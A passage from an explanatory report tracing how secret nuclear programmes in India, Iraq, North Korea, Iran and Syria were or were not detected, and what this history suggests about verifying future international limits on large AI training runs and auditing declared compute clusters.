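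Canadian nuclear experts learned more by visiting CIRUS in June 1968, and they came away uneasy. They told American diplomats that one load of its fuel had been irradiated lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kg a year if it wished, according to a declassified telegram described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Making that much would require more than 90 percent of the reactor's full output, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. The finding about the fuel was firmer, and it supported what Hughes had inferred four years earlier from the timing of the core changes.

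*India's Nuclear Intentions* (US Embassy in Canada, 1972) reports that officials of the Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator, told the embassy in March 1972 that India had stopped releasing statistics on plutonium production about 18 months earlier (around September 1970). Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and other Canadian officials responded by warning India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

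When India stopped publishing figures, outside observers could not tell whether its programme was speeding up or had broken down. They naturally took the silence as a sign that India had something to hide. But the reprocessing plant leaked in the same year, and its managers might have stopped publishing because they were embarrassed to have nothing to report.

### The forecasts of 1972

In 1971, American arms-control officials asked allies to comment on a State Department paper about India's nuclear capabilities and intentions, according to *Pages 76-64 from FCO 66324* (2023), a summary of a British file. In the winter of 1971–72, around the time of India's war with Pakistan, several secret sources told American intelligence that India would soon test a nuclear device. The test was still more than two years away, but the reports agreed with one another and seemed reliable enough to make Washington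 look at the question again.

The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects the assessments that followed. On 14 January 1972, analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that India could produce some 20 to 30 weapons. At 5 kg a weapon, the amount Rajaraman uses, that would take 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. To supply even 100 kg, CIRUS would have had to average about 84 percent of full output since the start of 1963, and the Trombay plant would have had to separate all of that plutonium. The analysts may have been including future production. As an estimate of what India already had, their figure was several times too high, since PURNIMA was about to take nearly all the separated plutonium.

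The error had little practical effect, because one device was enough for a test and everyone agreed that India could make one, though they disagreed about how quickly. Lorne Gray, who had negotiated the 1960 fuel letter with India, came back from a visit and told American diplomats that a device would take three or four years. He also thought there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and Homi Sethna, the new chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, were in office, because Sethna opposed it. Officials at the Canadian regulator thought that India needed a year at most, based on its ability to make plutonium. Miller Hudson, the science attaché at the embassy in Ottawa, suspected that Sethna had misled Gray.

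Hudson was right about Sethna, who advocated the bomb. The explosion came about 20 months after Gandhi's approval, which put the timing between the two Canadian views. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a major cause of delay was the initiator, a small device that releases a burst of neutrons at the right instant, which was not ready until about two weeks before the test. Forecasts based only on plutonium could not account for this delay.

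Also in 1972, the Canadian regulator quoted by Schneider judged that India could pass off a first device's worth of plutonium as scrap or processing losses. Whether that was realistic depends on the size of the stock. A badly run plant might claim to have lost 6 kg out of 100 kg, or 6 percent, but no auditor would accept a loss of 6 kg out of 20 kg, or 30 percent. India did not need to invent losses, because no outsider was auditing the plutonium and Ramanna could take the core material straight from PURNIMA.

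The hardest question was whether India had decided to test a device. In February 1972 the State Department's analysts thought it "entirely possible" that India already had one or more devices, but judged a test unlikely within months and possibly years away. British and Canadian officials saw no evidence of a decision. A Canadian diplomat added that India could not proceed without giving some sign of its intentions.

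In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to conduct a nuclear test in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision. Washington discounted the warning because it was not the official view of the Japanese foreign ministry.

The American intelligence agencies gave their formal joint view in a Special National Intelligence Estimate on 3 August 1972. They judged that India could produce a nuclear device within a few days to a year of deciding to, and that the chances of such a decision were "roughly even". David Schneider, then in charge of Indian affairs at the State Department, gave British officials about the same odds in September. On 7 September, Gandhi toured the Trombay centre, looked at a wooden model of the device and told the scientists to build it. They were to prepare for a test but needed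 her further approval to carry it out.

"Roughly even" was a vague but reasonable description of August 1972, when work on components had begun but the prime minister had not yet given the go-ahead. Critics later treated the phrase as an evasion. However, the estimate went out of date within five weeks, and the agencies did not revise it.

### The leads that nobody followed

One sign did appear in the spring of 1973, when John Pinajian, a scientist who represented the American Atomic Energy Commission in India, wanted to run an experiment at Trombay. The Indian commission had approved it, but Ramanna kept putting him off. Because of this and other trouble getting access to people and buildings, Pinajian concluded that India "may well have decided" to test. David Bane, the American consul in Bombay, passed this on as "subjective and impressionistic" but agreed that the Indians did not want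 Pinajian looking around. A month later Pinajian got some access and noticed that the staff responsible for experimental work were missing.

Secretary of State William Rogers knew of the report and asked for more information. But by January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi reported no rumours like those of 1972 and considered an early test less likely than in previous years, mainly because India's economic problems were getting worse. The diplomats also admitted that they knew little about the debate inside the Indian government.

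That debate involved very few people. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the scientific team at no more than 75 between 1967 and 1974, and names only Gandhi and two advisers as knowing of the project outside it. The army engineers who dug the test shaft in the Thar Desert believed they were digging a well. They struck water in January 1974 and had to start again in February at a village with a history of dry wells. The second shaft was ready only days before the test. Schneider (1974) reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that American diplomats learned of the explosion from India's foreign secretary two hours afterwards.

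The Intelligence Community Staff, a small group that helped the director of the CIA oversee all the intelligence agencies, investigated the failure. Its report, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), completed in July, attributed the failure mostly to two causes, the first of which was low priority. Analysis and reporting on India's programme "fell off" in the 20 months before the test, almost exactly the period in which India was building the device. The agencies had no "sense of urgency", and the investigators thought this might reflect the attitudes of the policymakers the agencies served.

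The National Security Archive describes President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, as occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union and largely uninterested in the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1972, Kissinger ordered a study of a possible Indian test. It reached him on 1 September and then languished.

The other main finding was poor communication. Analysts did not tell the people who gathered intelligence what they needed, and each office assumed that the "other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. The investigators listed Pinajian's suspicions among the leads the agencies should have pursued. They also thought the findings in the August 1972 estimate had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a decision. Raising the odds from 50 to 60 percent would hardly have changed anyone's policy, so the neglect after the estimate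 looks like the more serious fault.

In the most striking example, analysts specifically requested photographs from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, but then failed to ask the government's photo-interpretation centre to study them. The Archive infers that the pictures covered the Thar Desert. The centre's analysts might not have recognised the shaft, since soldiers digging what looked like a well on an army range are not an obvious sign of a nuclear test. American satellites found preparations for another test in 1995, and pressure from Washington stopped it, but American intelligence gave no warning before India exploded more devices in 1998.

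The agencies had concentrated on capabilities more than intentions, and learning about intentions would have meant getting a source into the nuclear establishment or Gandhi's small circle. India's plans remained unclear to them even after the test. In August 1974 a new American estimate judged it likely that India would secretly go on to produce a few weapons, but India did not decide to do so until the 1980s.

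### Suspicions about the Rajasthan reactor

After the test, some Canadians wondered whether CIRUS was the only source of the plutonium. Gray said publicly that the material could not have come from the power reactor in Rajasthan, which was under IAEA inspection. Officials at the Canadian regulator, who had inspected all the Canadian-assisted sites in India, privately disagreed. According to the US State Department cable from Ottawa, they disagreed because they knew of at least "several" fuel bundles that had left the Rajasthan reactor with a burn-up well below 600 megawatt-days per tonne. The usual figure for a power reactor of this type is about 6,700, according to Rajaraman.

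Operators of a Canadian CANDU power reactor, the type at Rajasthan, can change fuel a few bundles at a time while the reactor is running. They do not have to shut it down, which outsiders might notice, and the American embassy commented that this could help an operator get around inspectors' checks on burn-up. The officials did not accuse India of using Rajasthan plutonium in the device. They thought Gray might be technically correct about the device, but that the reactor had still added something to the stock.

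The amounts suggest that fuel from the Rajasthan reactor could not have added much plutonium. At a burn-up of 600 megawatt-days per tonne, a tonne of fuel contains a little over half a kilogram of plutonium, so a 6 kg core would need about ten tonnes, or more than 500 bundles at under 20 kg each. The low burn-up also has an innocent explanation, because the first fuel to leave any new reactor has not been in it for long. The Rajasthan reactor was less than two years old when India tested its device, and the Trombay plant was under repair for much of that time. Rajasthan fuel could scarcely have cooled and been reprocessed in time for a core that scientists were already testing in February 1974, so Gray's statement about the device was probably right.

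In the same cable, the embassy said it had found no sign that any of the three Canadian agencies involved had held or planned a full review of what their own people knew, and warned that important information might be lost for good. It cited a senior nuclear official who remembered, only in hindsight, overhearing a researcher at Trombay discuss the electrical conductivity of fine gold wire with someone from India's defence ministry, apparently in 1968. The conversation seemed significant after the test because some bomb detonators work by vaporising a thin wire. It may have had nothing to do with the device, however, since according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India used a different type of detonator.

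### What the declassified files cannot show

The American and Canadian papers record what officials believed about Trombay, but they are not enough to establish how much plutonium India had. A historian would need the operating records of the reactor and the reprocessing plant, which remain secret. Records of the plant's krypton releases would also help. Cutting up and dissolving used fuel releases krypton, so the yearly totals would show roughly how much fuel the plant had processed, and therefore whether the plant or the reactor was the reason India had separated so little plutonium.

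India is unlikely to publish any of this soon. Four decades after the test, the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research group, still had to estimate the country's stocks from outside. In 2007 Ramana and a colleague used India's right-to-information law to ask for the cost of making, transporting and reprocessing fuel for a new reactor. Officials refused, citing national security and economic interest, and the appeals failed.

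The decision to test is even harder to document. The scientists deliberately kept very few records of how they developed the device or who decided what, so most of the story comes from interviews many years later. Witnesses sometimes contradict one another, even on whether the defence minister heard about the test before or after it happened. American censors removed the discussion of satellite photography from the post-mortem before its release, so outsiders cannot check what the pictures showed.

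Ramana can imagine that the plutonium records are in an archive at Trombay, sorted by year, but can think of no way they might be opened unless India gives up its nuclear weapons, as South Africa did at the end of apartheid.

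## How later secret nuclear plants were found

After 1974 the countries that sold nuclear equipment began to insist on the inspection rights they had lacked at CIRUS and Trombay. Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. A few of the treaty's members then built nuclear plants in secret. Spies, defectors and exiles usually exposed these plants, and inspectors came later to work out what had happened there.

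### Export rules after 1974

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India four days after the test and ended it in 1976. In 1975 seven exporters (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London to agree on common terms, so that buyers could no longer turn to the seller with the weakest conditions. These countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

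The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports for any nuclear explosive, even one it called peaceful. It also had to accept IAEA safeguards on any imports that were on a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel, heavy water and specialised equipment. Members agreed to exercise restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology, and a buyer that copied an imported plant of this kind had to put the copy under safeguards too. These terms would have covered CIRUS and its plutonium. But a country that built both its reactor and its reprocessing plant without imports could still have kept inspectors out.

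The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, a country that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state could buy American reactors and fuel only if it accepted comprehensive safeguards. India refused, but the United States had signed a long-term agreement to fuel the Tarapur power station. President Jimmy Carter approved two last shipments in 1980, and the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes. France then took over as supplier without asking for comprehensive safeguards, so the American law had little effect on India. The Suppliers Group did not adopt the same condition until 1992. It exempted India in 2008, in return for safeguards on India's civilian reactors. These did not include CIRUS, which India shut down in 2010.

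### Why inspectors kept to declared material

The model for comprehensive safeguards is INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. It gives the agency the right and the duty to see that safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Read literally, this includes material the government failed to report.

The detailed provisions limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, where the inspectors' main job was accounting for nuclear material. How much they could inspect a facility depended on how much material it handled, so in the 1980s much of the work took place in Japan, West Germany and Canada, which had large nuclear industries. Industrial countries had wanted these limits because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and take trade secrets.

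The standard arrangements also required a government to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The rules therefore allowed a government to spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the agency.

Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that this system "repeatedly failed to detect" undeclared facilities. The best-known cases were discovered in quite different ways.

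| Case | Declared | Hidden | First found by | Time unseen | What inspectors did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | An Iraqi defector and American intelligence | About 9 years | Searched the whole country under UN ceasefire terms |
| North Korea, 1992 | Reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon; about 90 grams of plutonium | Further plutonium separation; two waste sites | IAEA inspectors, from samples; American satellites for the waste sites | About 3 years | Asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused |
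| Iran, Natanz, 2002 | Research reactors and laboratories; a power reactor under construction | Enrichment plant under construction; earlier centrifuge tests | An exile group made it public; American intelligence reportedly knew already | About 2 years for the plant, 17 for the centrifuge programme | Took swipe samples and, for a time, used wider access rights |
| Syria, 2007 | A very small research reactor near Damascus | A reactor suited to making plutonium | Israeli intelligence, reportedly from stolen photographs | About 6 years | Made one visit, after Israel had bombed the site |
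| Iran, Fordow, 2009 | Natanz and other sites | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain | American, British and French intelligence | At least 3 years | Visited within weeks, then inspected regularly |

### Iraq's magnets

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year in the 1980s and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there. After Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981, the scientists chose to enrich uranium with calutrons, a method from the Second World War. A calutron shoots charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Calutrons use so much electricity that other countries had abandoned them, and exporters were not watching for orders for their parts.

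The UN ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq. A defector described Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and American satellites photographed large disc-shaped objects that Iraqi crews were moving. In June an IAEA team caught up with a convoy near Fallujah and photographed calutron magnets on the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme the next month.

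The reactor fuel that accountancy covered at Tuwaitha was still there, so accountancy had not exactly failed. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel in the months between two inspections, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors would have noticed the loss at their next visit, perhaps too late to prevent a bomb. In Baker's account, Iraq's near success despite inspections drove governments to strengthen the whole system.

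### How North Korea's plutonium contradicted its report

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first report to the IAEA, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in March 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the declared reprocessing plant.

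Plutonium contains a natural clock. A small part of it is plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which sets the clock back to zero. If *t* is the number of years since the last separation, then, ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.048 × t) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea's account had been true, all the plutonium that inspectors sampled in mid-1992 would have had nearly the same ratio, a little over 11 percent. The samples instead pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

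In the North Korean samples, the plutonium left in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that the plant had extracted. Waste and extracted plutonium from the same fuel should have the same mix, so there had to be other plutonium that the inspectors had not seen.

These measurements showed that the report was false, but not by how much, because contamination on a wall can reveal when someone separated plutonium but not whether it was grams or kilograms. American estimates went as high as enough for one or two bombs. The waste might have revealed the amount, and American satellite pictures showed two places near the plant where North Korea seemed to have buried and disguised waste stores. The IAEA asked to see them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, a day before it would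 have taken effect, but the following year it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how long each rod had been inside. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors at a declared site exposing undeclared activity. Inspectors could detect the secret work from traces on the walls at Yongbyon because North Korea had done it in the same plant that it later opened to inspection. Work done with separate equipment at another site would have left no traces there for them to find.

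### Natanz and the dust at Kalaye Electric

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. That December, independent analysts used satellite pictures to identify it as an enrichment plant, and IAEA officials first saw it in February 2003.

Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to report Natanz, since no uranium had arrived there. It had a case about the building because of the 180-day rule, so "undeclared" describes Natanz less accurately than it describes the other sites. But Iran had also tested centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that separate isotopes by weight) with uranium it had imported from China in 1991 without telling the agency. Both the import and the tests were breaches.

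Inspectors established this largely through environmental sampling, which the agency developed after its experience in Iraq. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium particles perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across. A mass spectrometer then measures the isotopes in single particles. A particle with a clearly higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium must have been enriched somewhere.

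Iran maintained that it had not enriched any uranium. It delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until August 2003, and had refurbished the rooms by then. Inspectors' swipe samples still picked up enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had run enrichment tests. Swipe samples don't show who enriched the uranium, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that most of the highly enriched particles had probably come into Iran on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

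### Two sites that intelligence agencies found first

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in a short letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site. Iran had probably written because it knew the site had been discovered. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make uranium for a bomb. The rules were less favourable to Iran this time, because in 2003 it had accepted a new requirement to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran renounced the requirement in 2007, but the agency held that a country could not do so on its own.

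Syria's reactor stood near the Euphrates, inside a building that hid its shape. Israel bombed it in September 2007, but the United States did not tell the IAEA that it had been a reactor until April 2008. By the time inspectors came that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles.

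Paperwork helped to undermine Syria's account. Baker cites the IAEA's finding that the Syrian atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Baker uses the case to argue that compulsory reporting is useful even when governments lie, because detailed lies are easier to disprove.

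### The Additional Protocol and special inspections

INFCIRC/153 already allowed inspections beyond the declared sites. If the IAEA considers a country's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection at another location. The country has to agree, though the IAEA's board can tell it that access is urgent. In practice, such a request is close to a public accusation. The IAEA has carried out only one special inspection, in 1992, when Romania's new government asked it to look into plutonium work under the former dictatorship. North Korea refused the only other one the agency requested, and the agency never requested one for the Syrian sites.

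The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to make such questions routine. A country that accepts it has to report much more than nuclear material, including:

- uranium mines and research on the fuel cycle
- workshops that make centrifuges and similar equipment
- every building on a nuclear site
- exports of specialised equipment, and imports when the agency asks about them

Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can take environmental samples, and a government cannot keep them out just because a building contains no nuclear material. Baker describes the political bar to these visits as much lower than under the older agreements.

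The protocol is voluntary, and it limits what inspectors can do. At places the country has not reported, they have a right only to take environmental samples, and a government that cannot admit them may offer a neighbouring location instead. They are also not supposed to check every item in a declaration mechanically. Above all, they need to know where to go, because a swipe can show that someone handled uranium in a room only if inspectors pick that room. Sampling the air or water of a whole region could help them decide where to look, but it requires separate approval from the board.

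Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it. Syria had not accepted it when it built its reactor. The countries that inspectors would most like to search have been able to refuse the protocol or stop applying it.

### Access in Iran up to December 2026

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) traces a second major investigation of Iran to 2019. It began much as the first had. Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018 and publicly named a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors who took samples there in 2019 found uranium particles. By May 2025 the IAEA was reporting on four locations where Iran had never declared its nuclear work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence of violations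 there but none of a current secret programme.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency at the end of the month. By November 2025, the agency was again inspecting many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit (IAEA 2025), but another war began in February 2026.

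Director General Rafael Grossi reported at the agency's November 2026 board meeting that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. The agency does not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Iran has withheld the plans and told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, which nobody has been able to verify (i24NEWS, 2026, *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant*). Iran has declared the plant, but inspectors have learned little from the declaration except that the plant exists.

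The larger worry is the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA figure cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency defines as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. As the bombing began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant share was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. The agency can no longer verify this stock, which it used to check best, and now reports that it cannot rule out diversion of declared material.

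Outside analysts are again looking for candidate sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* singles out the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme. That is a reason to watch the site, but it is not evidence that Iran is enriching uranium there.

The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. News reports differ on the grounds. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the vote to the old investigation of uranium traces. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's refusal of access since the strikes, for which the board had again found it non-compliant in June 2026. Xinhua's *Iran slams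 IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry denies any breach and blames the attacks for the loss of access. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", while the four Western powers quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any Security Council action.

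### Plants that are missing from the record

Everything known about secret plants comes from those that somebody found. Suppose outsiders have discovered four. If they find 80 percent of such plants, there were five in all and one is still hidden. If they find half, there were eight and four are still hidden. The four discoveries alone can't show which case is true. The times in the table probably understate how long secret plants stay hidden, because a plant that has stayed hidden for 25 years isn't in it.

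Confessions provide a partial check on inspections, since they reveal activities that inspectors missed. Libya, which had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1980, gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It disclosed this while preparing its first report under the Additional Protocol, which suggests that wider reporting duties can reveal secret activities even without a search.

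Some evidence also suggests that a complete weapons programme is hard to hide. It needs a reactor or an enrichment plant, hundreds of specialists and usually foreign parts, and seismometers can detect a test. No member of the treaty is known to have kept such a programme secret through to a first explosion. But a government could build bombs without testing them. South Africa, which was outside the treaty at the time, built six bombs and dismantled them before admitting in 1993 that they had existed.

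### What writers on AI take from the nuclear record

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, with the IAEA as a model. It credits the agency's monitoring with "uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities" and plutonium production in the early 2000s. This overstates the agency's role in finding the facilities, since an Iranian exile group made Natanz public and Western intelligence services exposed Fordow. The agency did prove that Iran had enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop the exiles had also named, and it documented small plutonium experiments that Iran had not reported.

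Al Ramiah and colleagues correctly say that inspectors found the discrepancies in North Korea. They also say the discrepancies led the country to withdraw from the treaty. That fits its 1993 announcement that it would withdraw better than its actual departure ten years later, during a dispute over uranium enrichment. Baker and colleagues describe the general pattern more accurately: the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

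Inspectors did not find Natanz by checking Iran's declared laboratories, so it is not a good precedent for finding a hidden AI cluster by auditing known ones. The closest precedent is North Korea, where detection depended on residues in a shared plant. Similarly, an audit of a declared cluster might catch an unreported run that had used the same chips or left files on the same machines. It would find no such evidence of a run kept entirely separate.

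Baker and colleagues seem to accept this. They started from the IAEA's framework, but they rate inspections for hidden AI clusters as only a supplement, because someone has to identify a suspicious building first. They put more weight on tracing chips and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence sources. Large AI projects employ many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But India kept its test secret with a scientific team of no more than 75, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people an AI project needs.

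Baker's earlier study is more hopeful about the nuclear record. The strongest system, comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol, has no known major failures. But it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and both counts leave out any cheating that was never detected. Baker recommends that governments start with a limited AI system whose powers they can extend quickly once there is political will. The IAEA grew in this way, from research reactors to whole countries, but its biggest extension came six years after the discoveries in Iraq and was voluntary.

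Several doubts about the comparison come from writers who use it. Baker acknowledges that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian and commercial uses. Instead of material accounting, they propose a worldwide register that follows each chip from the factory. It would have to run largely automatically, and its value would depend on how few chips escaped it.

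Political will is another difficulty. Baker expects governments to tolerate less cost and intrusion from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because they regard AI as a lower priority, but thinks this could change as the dangers become more pressing. On secrecy, Baker replies that countries have already disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed those of their missile bases, so revealing where data centers are would be no greater a concession. This is a fair answer about whether governments would admit inspectors to sites they report, but it does not help inspectors find the sites governments leave out.

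Ansari (2026) objects in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the devices a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are also the least developed. They could take up to four years to design and another four to spread widely. Ansari answers demands for unbreakable hardware by pointing to the IAEA's seals, which only have to reveal tampering. Current practice is well short of even that standard. Ansari found that the European, American and British arrangements for AI all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent check that they had disclosed every relevant training run.

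Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the nuclear system could not restrain North Korea, but defend it as the most successful model available because most countries have complied. Iran's situation since 2025 adds to the doubt about that system, because inspectors know roughly how much uranium is missing and the board has formally reported the breach, but neither has brought them closer to the material.

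## What an audit of a declared AI cluster can check

No government yet inspects AI clusters the way the IAEA inspects reactors. The laws passed so far require developers to report on themselves and their models. Researchers have proposed much more thorough audits that would track how a cluster's chips are used over time, but most of the tools exist only as designs or early tests.

### What developers have to report today

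Four laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers must report.

| Law | In force | Threshold | What the developer reports | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for new models | 10^25 FLOP | The model, to the European Commission, with technical documentation | Not required |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | Not required |
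| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus a company statement every two years | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus a company statement every year | Yearly |

Under the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, about 2,000 H100-equivalents would pass the European threshold in three months, and about 20,000 would pass the American one.

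The three state laws define thresholds that are the same in substance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would avoid most of those duties.

None of the four laws creates a list of declared clusters. New York's filing rule, the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a company to give its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Illinois requires the same. Neither filing covers data centers, chips or training runs. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies.

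Regulators may be able to add a question about clusters without a new law. Both statutes let the agency in charge design the form and decide what information it requires, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company might object, though, that the statute already lists what it has to disclose.

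Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and model reports, and can see all materials "reasonably necessary" to do so. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

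That description is fair as far as correctness goes, but the Illinois law does not tell the auditor to search for models the company has left out. An auditor could still argue for asking about them, because the safety framework has to cover the company's frontier models and nobody can confirm that it does without knowing which models the company has. It isn't clear how broadly auditors will read their task. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists see uncertainty over how the law will work and plan to seek changes before it takes effect.

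The European Commission can act more directly on omissions. If it learns of an unreported model that poses systemic risk, it can place the model under the stricter rules itself. But the Act gives it no routine way to search data centers for such models.

### Four claims to verify

The audits that Baker and colleagues describe would start from a much fuller declaration. Organisations would confidentially report their large clusters and what they used them for, including the code, the data and the finished models. Someone would then have to verify four claims:

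- The declared computing took place as the operator described it.
- The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing result on a safety test.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No other large clusters exist.

An auditor with access to a declared cluster can test the first three claims by examining its machines, records and power supply. This gives at best indirect clues about whether other clusters exist.

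Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a careful cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose auditors catch 99 percent of false reports about declared clusters, while other methods find 20 percent of hidden clusters. A company that wants to cheat will build a hidden cluster and face a 20 percent chance of exposure. Better audits of declared clusters would not raise that chance. A company might also combine violations, doing a little unreported work at a declared site and a little at a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit.

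### Logs, network taps and replay

During a training run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that moment. If the operator also keeps the code and the data in the order it was used, an auditor can use a method called replay: start from one checkpoint, repeat the computation and see whether it leads to the next.

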